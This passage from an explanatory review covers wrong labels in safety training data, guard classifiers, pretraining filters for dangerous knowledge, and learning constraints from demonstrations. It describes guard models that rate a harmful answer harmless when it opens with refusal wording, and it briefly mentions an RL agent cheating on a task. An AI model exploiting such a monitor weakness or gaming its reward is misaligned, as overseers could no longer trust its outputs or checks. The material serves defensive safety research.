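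Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, audited two widely used datasets of paired preferred and rejected answers, using the language model GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each answer was safe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because the annotators had marked the safer of two answers and often both were harmful. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe, and Kumar and colleagues explain that "rejected" often meant less helpful. They kept only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs, or 11.8%.

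The labels are not almost entirely backward, though these percentages make them sound that way. From the share of pairs that survived the filter, we can calculate how the rest divide.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Fully reversed pairs are rare in both collections. Most PKU-SafeRLHF pairs correctly rank one harmful answer below another but include no safe answer. Most HH-RLHF pairs contain little information about safety. The annotators mostly answered the question they were asked, and the error arises when someone uses their answers for a different purpose, as happened with Shutterstock's word list.

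Among pairs that contrast a safe answer with an unsafe one, about 2% have reversed labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and nearly 19% in HH-RLHF, although the two datasets have similar headline figures.

A preference pair can also train the wrong behavior when neither answer is unsafe. In one HH-RLHF example, the user asks for a US senator's home address. The rejected answer is a polite refusal, and the preferred one is "Sure, what's your question?" A model trained on this pair learns to favor agreeing over declining.

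The judge also makes mistakes. Kumar and colleagues compared it with human labels on 200 responses from their experiments, and it agreed on 93%. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, it had called an unsafe response safe, so the 82.2% is unlikely to be an overestimate, but the 87.2% may be. Of the 100 responses in that sample that the judge called safe, 13 were unsafe. If the same error rate held for HH-RLHF, about 76% of its rejected answers would be safe, which is still a large majority.

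It is less clear how much these labels harm a trained model, because Kumar and colleagues didn't train on the unfiltered pairs. They do offer an indirect comparison, in which they used DPO to train models stripped of their built-in refusals and then tested them on three sets of harmful prompts. After training on the filtered pairs, Llama-3-8B gave harmful responses to about 22% of the prompts and Qwen3-8B to 38%. After training on 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails, another safety dataset, the rates were 72% and 59%, even though this was four times as much data.

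Kumar and colleagues suspect that the BeaverTails pairs are noisier, since the trained models also agreed with the labels on held-out pairs much less often. But BeaverTails differs in other ways, with only 4,617 prompts and almost ten pairs for each, and the training procedure matters too. When Kumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the same pairs in stages, from easy to hard, its harmful responses fell from 59% to 23%. Wrong labels therefore can't fully explain that model's results, though training in stages helped Llama-3-8B only slightly.

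Reading ten random pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF would have been enough to notice the problem, since about eight of the preferred answers would be unsafe. But developers usually download such datasets and train on them without reading the pairs, and a user who receives a harmful answer to a harmful question has little reason to complain.

### Guard models that rely on refusal wording

Developers also train content classifiers known as *guard models*. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined the training data for some of them. One dataset, WildGuardMix, contains 21,286 answers to harmful prompts. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "harmless". In another dataset, GR-Train, 114 of 19,750 refusals (about 0.6%) are labeled "harmful".

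Each of those labels may be correct, since a plain refusal is harmless. But an answer can contain both refusal wording and harmful content, and WildGuardMix has no example of that. As with "kill" and the person in the toy model, the two features always appear together, so nothing in the data trains a guard to distinguish refusal wording from harmlessness.

Feng and colleagues found that guards trained on these datasets rely on refusal wording and sometimes classify a harmful answer as harmless because of it. Some guards with undisclosed training data have the same weakness. It was much weaker in two guards trained on data with more varied safe answers, such as ones that explain a danger or redirect the user. They also removed most of the effect by suppressing a small number of a guard's internal components, and the guards still detected genuine refusals about as well as before.

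As with the yew-berry question, a test set with the same gap as the training data wouldn't reveal the weakness. The weakness also affects research on refusal training, which often uses guard models to score responses. Lu and colleagues used one to measure how safely their models responded. If it relied on refusal wording, some responses that apologized and then helped anyway may have counted as safe.

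### Finding wrong labels

People can't check 92,840 pairs by hand, so auditors need a way to decide which labels to look at. *Confident learning*, which Curtis Northcutt and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses a model's disagreement with the labels:

1. Split the data into parts. For each part, train a model on the others and have it estimate the probability of each label.
2. For each label, average the model's confidence in that label over all the examples that carry it. This average is the label's threshold.
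3. Flag an example if the model's confidence in a different label reaches that label's threshold.

Suppose the model is on average 80% confident about prompts labeled "dangerous" and 90% confident about prompts labeled "harmless", and the method uses these averages as thresholds. It flags a prompt labeled "harmless" if the model gives it an 85% chance of being dangerous, because 85% is above the 80% threshold. It doesn't flag a prompt labeled "dangerous" if the model gives it an 85% chance of being harmless, because 85% is below the 90% threshold. Separate thresholds keep the method from flagging too many examples when the model is generally overconfident about one label.

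Northcutt and two other colleagues later used the method on the ten popular test sets mentioned earlier, where an average of 3.4% of labels were wrong. Human reviewers confirmed that about half of the labels it flagged were wrong. Checking labels at random would have turned up about one error in 30, so with the method they found roughly 15 times as many errors per label checked. The gain may be smaller for labels about harm.

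The method works when errors are scattered, because the model learns the correct pattern from the other examples and the wrong labels stand out. It works poorly when the errors form a pattern, as with the annotator who marks every mention of poison as dangerous, because the model learns that pattern too and flags nothing. In PKU-SafeRLHF, where four out of five preferred answers are unsafe, a model that learned to equate "preferred" with "safe" would be more likely to flag correct labels than wrong ones.

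Finding such errors requires a judgment independent of the labels, as in Kumar and colleagues' audit, and the results depend considerably on the judge. Given the same instructions and the same 200 responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human labels 93% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 91%, the guard model Llama-Guard-2 84.5%, and the much newer Claude Sonnet 5 only 82%. A more capable model isn't necessarily a better auditor, perhaps because its threshold for calling a response unsafe differs from the human labelers'.

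## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data with imperfect labels

A model trained to refuse questions about dangerous viruses may still be able to answer them. If its developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone with some skill can remove the refusals with further training. Some developers therefore remove text about a dangerous subject before training, so that the model never learns it.

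Here, the forbidden set F is the set of documents or individual tokens that a classifier flags in the training data. An omission leaves dangerous text in the data, and the model learns from it. Over-breadth removes harmless text, as C4's word list did, so the model knows less about harmless subjects.

### What a keyword filter removes

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on web text without material related to biological weapons. They used a language model to extract a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 research papers, and flagged any document containing at least two of them. The strong version of the filter removes every flagged document, or 8.42% of the main training set. A more selective version runs a classifier on the flagged documents and keeps those classified as harmless.

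In a test on 30,330 documents, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) attributes these figures to a biology classifier, but O'Brien and colleagues report them for the keyword blocklist alone.

Both figures depend heavily on the test documents. The blocklist had already flagged all 7,664 ordinary web pages in the test, so the test included no web pages that the blocklist had missed. The 98% recall comes almost entirely from research papers and texts that a language model adapted from them. Recall on ordinary web pages could be much lower.

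Precision seems to be much lower on web pages. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to check about 75,000 flagged pages, and it classified only 11% as relevant to the target. If that share is typical, about 30 million of the 34.5 million documents the blocklist removed were irrelevant.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) audited a classifier for harmful text in general and found a similar problem. Of 975 documents that the classifier gave its most severe rating, the audit confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign. Typical false positives included source code and safety data sheets, which explain how to handle chemicals safely.

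The blocklist did little measurable damage despite its low precision. The table shows average scores on questions about dangerous biology, where guessing scores about 25%, and on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Filter used throughout training | Dangerous biology | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, then classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% |

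The general scores probably held up because the web is so large that other documents covered the same material as the ones removed. O'Brien and colleagues also trained the filtered models on as many tokens as the unfiltered one. Each row describes a single model, so differences of a point or two may be chance, and an average over general tests could hide a larger loss in a field such as immunology.

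The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge, even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. But they could answer questions about dangerous biology when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Filtering limits only what a model learns in training, so it offers little protection if the model can look up the same information with a search tool.

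### Removing tokens instead of documents

Small models have so little weapons knowledge that it is hard to test them for it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore used medicine as a stand-in. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep them ignorant of medicine while preserving their knowledge of related subjects such as biology.

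One study compared a filter that drops whole medical documents with one that works on individual tokens. The strictest token filter replaces each medical token with a placeholder. A milder one leaves the token in place as context but doesn't train the model to predict it.

Rathi and Radford compared the filters by asking how much computing power it would take to train an unfiltered model to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. If it would take only a thirtieth of the power used to train the filtered model, the filter has caused a *compute slowdown* of 30. For their largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with the strictest token filter.

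A 1,000-word travel article might include 50 words on treating malaria. A document filter has to keep or drop the whole article, while a token filter can remove just those 50 words. Such fragments matter because models can learn from them. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from short quotations in English documents.

The filtered models often answered medical questions with nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". If a filter removes a harmless subject by mistake, a user who asks about it may get a wrong answer with no sign that a filter caused it, so complaints are unlikely to expose the mistake.

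Developers can still train a filtered model to refuse questions about the missing subject. After such training, models whose data had passed through the strictest token filter refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other requests notably more often. The model trained on document-filtered data refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical questions.

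### The first errors cost the most

Rathi and Radford's best token classifier was about 89% accurate, measured against labels from another automatic method that also made mistakes. They then flipped some of its labels at random to make them worse, and trained models with up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data.

Let a be the classifier's accuracy and r the share of labels flipped. A label ends up correct if it was right and stayed the same, which has probability a(1 − r), or if it was wrong and the flip corrected it, which has probability r(1 − a). The error rate is therefore

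1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

With a = 0.89 and r = 0.1, the error rate is 1 − 0.801 − 0.011 = 0.188, so flipping a tenth of the labels raises it from 11% to 18.8%.

The error rate grows steadily with r, by about 0.78 percentage points for each percentage point of flipped labels. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective when the labels were good, but further errors made little difference once the labels were already bad.

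One likely reason is that a model learns most from the first examples of a subject. Missing another 1% of the medical text doubles the amount the model sees if the filter already misses 1%, but adds only a thirtieth if it already misses 30%.

Randomly flipped labels let through scattered medical words, while a real classifier is more likely to miss whole passages, such as forum posts where patients describe an illness in everyday language. A coherent passage probably teaches a model more than the same number of scattered words, so a real classifier's errors could do more damage at the same error rate.

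Labels can be useful without marking every token precisely. Rathi and Radford trained token classifiers on labels for whole documents or sentences, and the resulting filters were only slightly worse than those trained on token-level labels. They also trained a larger classifier on the output of a weaker one. The larger classifier was more accurate than the weaker one for tokens but did worse for documents.

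### Filtering more to miss less

If designers can't make a classifier more accurate, they can lower its threshold for removing text. This raises recall but lowers precision. Suppose a training set of a million tokens contains 50,000 medical ones, and compare two thresholds.

| Threshold | Medical tokens removed | Other tokens removed | Medical tokens left | Other tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
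| Normal | 90% | 2% | 5,000 | 931,000 |
| Low | 99.5% | 30% | 250 | 665,000 |

The low threshold leaves a twentieth as much medical text but keeps more than two thirds of everything else. Rathi and Radford found that a large enough model can learn most harmless subjects from what remains. Even a poor classifier can therefore filter effectively, given enough computing power.

But the more aggressive filters made models worse in every area, and a developer has to pay for a larger model or more training to make up the difference. As the threshold is lowered, the filter first removes the text that most resembles medicine, so the model is likely to lose more ability in biology than in poetry.

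O'Brien and colleagues also set a very low threshold for their second-stage classifier, removing any document that scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. This removed about 5% of documents in the final phase of training, compared with 2% at a threshold of 0.5.

### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

Shilov and colleagues deal with missed documents using a different method, *selective gradient masking*, which reserves a small part of the model for the forbidden subject and deletes that part after training. It builds on gradient routing, which *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced.

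A language model consists of layers that contain attention heads, which combine information from different words, and simpler units called neurons. In one experiment, the reserved part was 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer. The method sorts the training text into three groups, which it treats differently:

1. For text labeled forbidden, the software calculates the usual change to every parameter but applies it only to the reserved part.
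2. For text labeled harmless, it switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.
3. For unlabeled text, it trains the whole model normally.

After training, the software sets all the reserved parameters to zero.

Forbidden text that the classifier failed to recognize belongs to the unlabeled group, so it can change any parameter. But much of what the model learns from it still ends up in the reserved part, an effect called *absorption*. A neuron's outgoing weights change in proportion to how active it is. Suppose that, after training on labeled examples, a reserved neuron responds to virology with an activity of 9 and an ordinary neuron with an activity of 1. If the error signal is the same for both, an unlabeled virology text changes the reserved neuron's weights nine times as much. This makes the reserved neuron better at virology, which strengthens the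 effect.

To test the method, Shilov and colleagues used children's stories in English and Spanish and treated Spanish as the forbidden subject. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved part, a model with 64 million parameters predicted Spanish about as well as a normal model that had trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of these two numbers *leakage*:

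leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007.

A plain filter has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model trains normally on everything the filter misses. With selective gradient masking, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabeled. At 40%, a leakage of 0.02 would mean that the model learned only as much from 287 million missed tokens as it normally would from 5.7 million.

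To see where the knowledge went, Shilov and colleagues measured how strongly each language changed each part of the model when they masked nothing. Spanish changed the reserved part much more than English did, as absorption predicts, but it changed the rest of the model only slightly less than English did. They conclude that the size of the changes doesn't fully explain the low leakage and that their direction probably matters too.

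Spanish may also be an unusually easy subject to isolate, since it shares few words with English. Virology and ordinary medicine share much of their vocabulary, so absorption may work less well there.

The test also assumed that the text labeled harmless was harmless. If a classifier labels a Spanish story as English, the method switches off the reserved part and trains the rest of the model on Spanish, with nothing to absorb the mistake. *Selective modularity*, a research agenda on such methods, warns that switching off the reserved part needs care when labels are imperfect. A classifier should therefore label text as harmless only when it is very confident and leave the rest unlabeled.

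### When plain filtering is better

Shilov and colleagues also varied the classifier's false positive and false negative rates across their full range. Selective gradient masking generally removed Spanish more thoroughly than filtering did, unless the classifier caught all the Spanish text. Its advantage was especially large when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of that text.

But the masked models were worse at English in most cases, especially when the labels were good, so plain filtering is the better choice when labels are nearly perfect. Masking also does little to correct labels that are too broad. If a classifier labels an English story as Spanish, the story trains only the reserved part of the model, and deleting that part deletes what the model learned from the story.

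A second experiment used Wikipedia, with biology as the forbidden subject and labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier. The researchers trained models with 254 million parameters and compared masking against two filters. The narrow filter removed only biology articles, while the broad one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

The table shows how much less computing power an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model's performance. A figure of 95% means that it would need only 5% as much, which is a 20-fold slowdown for the filtered model.

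| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Broad filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative numbers mean that the filtered models did better than the unfiltered one, because they spent the saved training time on other subjects. The broad filter, which had higher recall, removed barely more biology knowledge than the narrow filter but did far more damage to knowledge of related subjects.

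Masking increased the slowdown for biology from 20 to about 100. Whether this justifies the loss in medicine and chemistry depends on how dangerous the remaining biology knowledge is. Masking had a smaller advantage when someone tried to restore the biology knowledge. The masked model and the broadly filtered model each needed 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with the unfiltered model, while the narrowly filtered model needed 85 million. A model that had learned biology and then undergone a standard "unlearning" procedure needed only 13 million.

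### Subjects that can be switched back on

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended gradient routing to several subjects at once, including virology and cybersecurity, each with its own removable module. When they removed half the labels, deleting the modules left the model about as good at the forbidden subjects as an unfiltered model after 60% of its training. With plain filtering, the figure was 85%. Neither number measures leakage directly, because a model can predict part of a virology paper just from knowing English.

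Modules also make it easier to correct a filter that is too broad. If a developer removes too much virology from the training data, restoring it takes more training. With a module, the developer can switch virology back on, though this restores both the dangerous and the harmless parts. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A module could stay on for a vetted laboratory and off for everyone else, much as Anthropic now offers Mythos and Fable with different safeguards. When Anthropic announced the method in July 2026, it hadn't used it in any production model.

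The missing labels in this experiment were also unlike most real errors, and Roland and colleagues say that errors that follow a pattern remain an open question. A different use of gradient routing provides some encouraging evidence. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a detector that recognized only one of several ways to cheat on a task. Deleting the reserved part removed nearly all the cheating, including the kinds the detector always missed.

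### Whether larger models learn more from what slips through

All these experiments used harmless subjects or indirect tests of dangerous knowledge, and the models were small compared with leading commercial ones. Within the range of sizes tested, filtering became more effective as models grew. In the Spanish experiment, leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

These results are less reassuring than they seem, because the slowdown compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one trained with the same computing power. Suppose computing power rises a thousandfold and the slowdown rises a hundredfold, from 30 to 3,000. An unfiltered model would then need ten times as much computing power to match the larger filtered model's knowledge of medicine as to match the smaller one's. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that their larger models were still better at the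 forbidden subjects in absolute terms.

Larger models also train on more text, so a classifier with the same recall misses more dangerous documents. If one document in 10,000 is dangerous and recall is 98%, the classifier misses 800 in a training set of 400 million documents and 8,000 in a set ten times as large. This matters if learning something dangerous takes a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the training data.

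Shilov and colleagues cite some evidence for a fixed number, a 2025 study in which Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that the number of malicious documents needed to change a model's behavior stayed roughly constant as models grew. But those documents were designed to have an effect, and planting a behavior may take far less text than teaching a science. Rathi and Radford think filtering could eventually become less effective again if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

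Developers can make the missing knowledge harder to restore by training the model against it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from the training data and, after every 50 normal training steps, used some of them for a step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Their model, which had about a billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, while a model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million. However, any medical document that the classifier misses still goes into normal training, and Glarou and Jaggi leave open how sensitive their method is to such errors.

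## Learning the forbidden set from safe demonstrations

Designers who can't specify a forbidden set may still know people who avoid it. *Inverse constraint learning* infers what is forbidden from those people's behavior. If an expert passes up a path with a higher reward, something on that path is probably forbidden.

In the delivery example from the section on constrained reinforcement learning, route A is safe and earns 10, while routes B and C are dangerous and earn 12 and 15. Suppose nobody has labeled the routes, but an experienced driver always takes A. A common method sets up a game between two programs. One finds the best policy under the current constraint, and the other finds the constraint that best separates this policy from the driver's behavior. With no constraint, the best policy takes C, which the driver never does, so the second program forbids C. The best policy then takes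 B, so the second program forbids B too. In the third round, the best policy takes A, as the driver does, and the game ends.

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, describe the general version, which Konwoo Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023. The second player chooses the cost function c that maximizes

J_c(learner) − J_c(expert),

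where J_c is the expected total cost. The difference is averaged over all tasks and over the learners from every round so far. Without the earlier learners, the second player could forbid B alone in round two, and the policy would go back to C.

Demonstrations can reveal omissions in the constraint that ordinary constrained reinforcement learning would miss. In the earlier example, nothing in the training log showed that C was missing its label. Here the driver's reward of 10 is a benchmark, and a policy that earns 15 suggests that the constraint omits a forbidden state.

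This works only for hazards that would increase the policy's reward. The earlier example also had a safe route D, with a reward of 2, and a dangerous route E, with a reward of 5. The policy takes neither while A is open, so the game ends with E still permitted. If roadworks then close A, the policy takes E. A demonstration in which A was closed and the driver took D would have prevented this.

### How much a demonstration leaves open

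Most demonstrations are consistent with more than one forbidden set. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, counted the possibilities on a grid of 25 cells, where an expert takes the shortest path from a start to a goal without entering a forbidden U-shape. Before any demonstration, there are 2²⁵ possible forbidden sets, or about 34 million. The first demonstration crosses seven cells, which must be safe, leaving 2¹⁸ possible sets, or about 262,000.

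| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible sets, using safe paths only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Possible sets, using inferred unsafe paths too | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

To get the second row, Chou and colleagues listed every path shorter than the demonstration. Since the expert wanted the shortest safe path, each of these must contain at least one forbidden cell. It is hard to tell which cell is forbidden in a long path, but if a path differs from the demonstration in only one cell, that cell must be forbidden.

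After four demonstrations, eight cells remain unvisited. Six of them are forbidden in all three sets that still fit the demonstrations. At least one of the other two is also forbidden, but no task has a shorter path that enters only one of them, so more demonstrations of this kind can't determine which. A designer who marks only the six certain cells will miss at least one hazard, and one who marks all eight may forbid a harmless cell.

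Chou and colleagues also prove that demonstrations can identify with certainty only an outer layer of the unsafe set, no thicker than the distance the machine can move in one step. Any path to a deeper point crosses this layer first, so the layer alone could explain why the expert stayed away. A machine like the expert's can't jump over a complete layer of that thickness, but a faster one might, as the vehicle in the cliff example jumped a strip two cells wide. In practice, the layer also has gaps. For instance, if the expert wants the shortest path, no shortcut touches only the middle of a long straight wall, so the method can't mark the middle as unsafe with certainty.

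### The learned set includes states that are already lost

In the cliff example, the edge comes after cell 9, and a vehicle at cell 7 with a speed of 3 can't avoid going over it. An expert driver avoids that state as carefully as the cliff. Someone watching can't tell whether the driver's rule is "don't go over the cliff" or "don't go over the cliff, and don't be at cell 7 with a speed of 3".

Qadri and colleagues prove this in general. Let T be the backward reachable tube of the true unsafe set U, which consists of U and the states from which entering U is unavoidable. A policy that never enters U also never enters T, since entering T would lead it to U, and a policy that never enters T also never enters U, since T contains U. Forbidding U and forbidding T therefore allow exactly the same policies and have the same optimal policies.

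They then show that the game recovers T. Suppose the first round has no constraint, and both the learner and the expert act with enough randomness to visit every state open to them. An ideal classifier trained to tell the two apart gives each state s the score

c(s) = log[ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s)],

where ρ is how often each of them visits s. Inside T the expert's frequency is zero and the score is infinite. Everywhere else the score is finite, so the states with infinite scores are exactly those in T.

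Real experts don't visit every safe state, though demonstrations of many tasks together cover more of them. The proof also assumes that wind and other disturbances are always as harmful as possible. When they are milder, an expert could pass through part of the tube unharmed, and the classifier would then learn that this part is safe.

To test the theorem, Qadri and colleagues simulated a car that had to reach various goals without hitting a round obstacle. One version could steer and change speed about twice as strongly as the other. They computed the true tube for each car and compared it with the set learned from about 200 demonstrations. Each learned set resembled the car's tube, and the less agile car's was larger. The errors were mostly in places the demonstrations hadn't covered. The more agile car's tube was hardly larger than the obstacle, which may explain why earlier researchers,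 who often used agile machines, thought they were recovering the unsafe set itself.

### Using the learned set on another vehicle

A learned tube is convenient for the vehicle in the demonstrations, because a shield needs the tube anyway. But the tube depends on that vehicle's brakes. The vehicle in the cliff example can reduce its speed by only 1 per step, so its demonstrations produce a set that forbids the cliff and four states in front of it. A new vehicle that can stop at once is safe in all four. If it uses the learned set, it can travel at a speed of 3 only as far as cell 6, although cell 9 would be safe. The excess grows quickly with speed. At a speed of 10, the old vehicle needs 45 cells to stop and the new one needs none.

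In the reverse case, the demonstrations come from the vehicle with strong brakes, and the learned set contains only the cliff. It omits the four states from which a vehicle with weak brakes can no longer avoid the cliff. If that vehicle's software only checks whether the next state is in the learned set, it will allow the vehicle to hold a speed of 3 at cell 4, and the vehicle will go over the edge three steps later.

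The omission is dangerous if engineers treat the learned set as a finished tube, which is tempting because it saves computation. It does no harm if they treat the set as the hazard and compute a new tube for the weak brakes, because that computation recovers the four states. Qadri and colleagues report no danger in this direction because they analyze only policies optimized for the new vehicle, which look ahead in the same way.

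They do expect too much caution when a constraint moves from a moderately agile vehicle to a sluggish one. Their assumption that the sluggish vehicle's tube contains the other's seems to rule this out if the learned set is exact. A sluggish vehicle outside its own tube can stay outside it forever, so it never has to enter the smaller tube. In the cliff example, brakes that reduce the speed by 2 give a set with one lost state, and recomputing it for the weak brakes produces the correct four lost states.

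One proposed remedy is to collect demonstrations from several vehicles and forbid only the states that every learned set forbids. For the vehicles with weak and strong brakes, this forbids exactly the cliff. But if any learned set mistakenly omits part of the cliff, the combined set omits it too. Rewards inferred from behavior have a similar problem, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites proofs that demonstrations under just two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can resolve it. The paper's own algorithms choose which dynamics to demonstrate under, because expert demonstrations are expensive.

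### When the expert wanted something else

All of this depends on the software having the correct reward, which describes what the expert was trying to achieve. Suppose a driver takes the coast road for the view, but the reward favors only the shortest route. The software will infer that the shorter inland road is forbidden, which is over-breadth. A wrong reward can also hide a hazard. If it wrongly includes a dislike of rough roads, the software may attribute a detour around a weak, potholed bridge to comfort and leave the bridge out of the forbidden set.

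An alternative is to infer a reward that explains everything the expert does, including the detours, and have the machine maximize it. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that this can be unsafe even with perfect demonstrations. In the delivery example, with a budget of 0.1, the best policy took the dangerous route B on 10% of trips and A on the rest. A reward under which this mixture is optimal has to value A and B equally, so taking B every time is also optimal, even though it uses ten times the budget.

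*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) describes an experiment on a 64-cell grid where a fifth of moves go in a random direction. The expert's policy had a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps. A policy trained on a reward inferred from 10,000 demonstrations, all of which reached the goal safely, had an 82.6% chance, because the inferred reward marked the goal but did not distinguish unsafe cells from their neighbors. Zhou and Li reduced this to 4.2% by checking each policy against a written safety formula and training the next one to avoid the violations. Writing that formula requires someone to list the unsafe cells, which learning from demonstrations was supposed to make unnecessary.

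Lindner and colleagues learn the hidden limits without inferring rewards. They describe each demonstrated policy by its average totals of certain features and assume that the limits apply to weighted sums of these totals. Suppose one driver averages 4 close passes and no minutes of speeding per trip, another averages no close passes and 2 minutes of speeding, and a third avoids both. Any mixture of these policies has totals between theirs, so it can't exceed a limit that all three respect. The method permits every such mixture and forbids everything else.

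This is a default-deny system in which the demonstrations determine what is permitted. A policy with 3 close passes and 1 minute of speeding lies outside the permitted region. It would be acceptable if the true limits were 4 close passes and 2 minutes of speeding, but it could be unsafe if the true constraint were a combined limit that all three drivers meet. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger region is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions.

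In simulated grids and at a simulated road junction, the new method's policies consistently stayed within the limits, even when the demonstrations showed only left and right turns and the test rewarded going straight. Policies based on inferred rewards usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars. With about 200 demonstrations, the new method also earned high rewards at the junction. When the permitted region was small, the software occasionally failed to find a policy inside it and left the car standing before the junction.

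The learned limits still worked when aggressive drivers replaced defensive ones in the simulation. They apply to features such as crashes and leaving the road, which mean the same thing in any traffic, whereas a tube of positions and speeds depends on how the vehicle moves.

### Experts who make mistakes

If an expert misses a better safe route, the software treats that route as unsafe and makes the forbidden set too broad. Designers can allow for this if they know roughly how good the expert is. Suppose a demonstrated path takes 110 seconds and the expert is never more than 10% slower than the fastest safe path. The fastest safe path then takes at least 100 seconds, so only paths that take less than 100 seconds are certain to be unsafe. Chou and colleagues note that a large allowance may leave little to learn.

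For a test with human drivers in a simulator, they used probabilities instead. They treated a path as certainly unsafe if its cost was below 90% of the demonstration's, and lowered the probability that it was unsafe steadily to zero as its cost approached the demonstration's. The method still located the obstacle, but with more error than in their experiments with computed demonstrations.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) drops the assumption that any demonstrator is optimal. Its method learns from several imperfect demonstrators by working with the whole set of rewards that could explain their behavior, but it infers rewards rather than prohibitions.

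When an expert demonstrates something dangerous, the learned forbidden set omits it, and this error is harder to repair. Chou and colleagues' method marks every cell on a demonstrated path as safe. In Lindner and colleagues' method, one driver who averages 6 close passes when the limit is 4 extends the permitted region to many mixtures that break the limit. The software has no other evidence about what is safe, so the error can't be seen in the data. Lindner and colleagues list the assumption that demonstrations are safe as a main limitation of their work.

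### Too few demonstrations

When demonstrations cover only some of the possible states, the error depends on how the method treats the others. If it forbids only the states it can prove unsafe, it allows some unsafe ones. Permitting only the states the expert visited has the opposite effect, because it also forbids safe states that the expert never reached.

Many methods fall between these extremes and can make both mistakes. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) traces this to a common design in which a network estimates the probability φ that each step is safe, then multiplies these probabilities to score the safety of the whole path. A path with 100 steps at φ = 0.99 scores only 0.37, so long paths can look unsafe even when each step looks fine. But the design also weights each path by the exponential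 of its reward. A step at φ = 0.5 halves a path's weight, while an extra reward of 1 multiplies it by 2.7, so an unfamiliar step that earns more reward can raise the weight overall. Papadopoulos and Vouros instead lower the estimated value of unfamiliar states so that it doesn't exceed that of the nearest demonstrated state.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) tests how well a learned constraint can replace true safety labels. Yang and Sibai used the learned constraint to label simulated runs, then trained a *barrier function* on those labels. This function is positive in safe states, and a filter changes the machine's actions only as much as needed to keep its value from falling below zero. The table compares the results with those of the same method trained on true labels.

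| Task | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Goals reached, learned labels | Goals reached, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot avoiding a disk | 0% | 0% | 81% | 86% |
| Balancing a pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car avoiding a square | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor avoiding the ground | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

The quadrotor did far worse than the others. Its state has six dimensions, and only 60 demonstrations covered them, compared with 150 for the simple robot, whose state has two. A shortcut in training also contributed, since collisions fell to 9.3% without it. For the simple robot, the learned constraint also forbade areas far from the disk, where the expert had never needed to go.

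These tests were also favorable because the expert followed a known controller and departed from it only for safety. Yang and Sibai point out that an expert who departs from the controller for other reasons, like the driver on the coast road, would make the learned set too broad.

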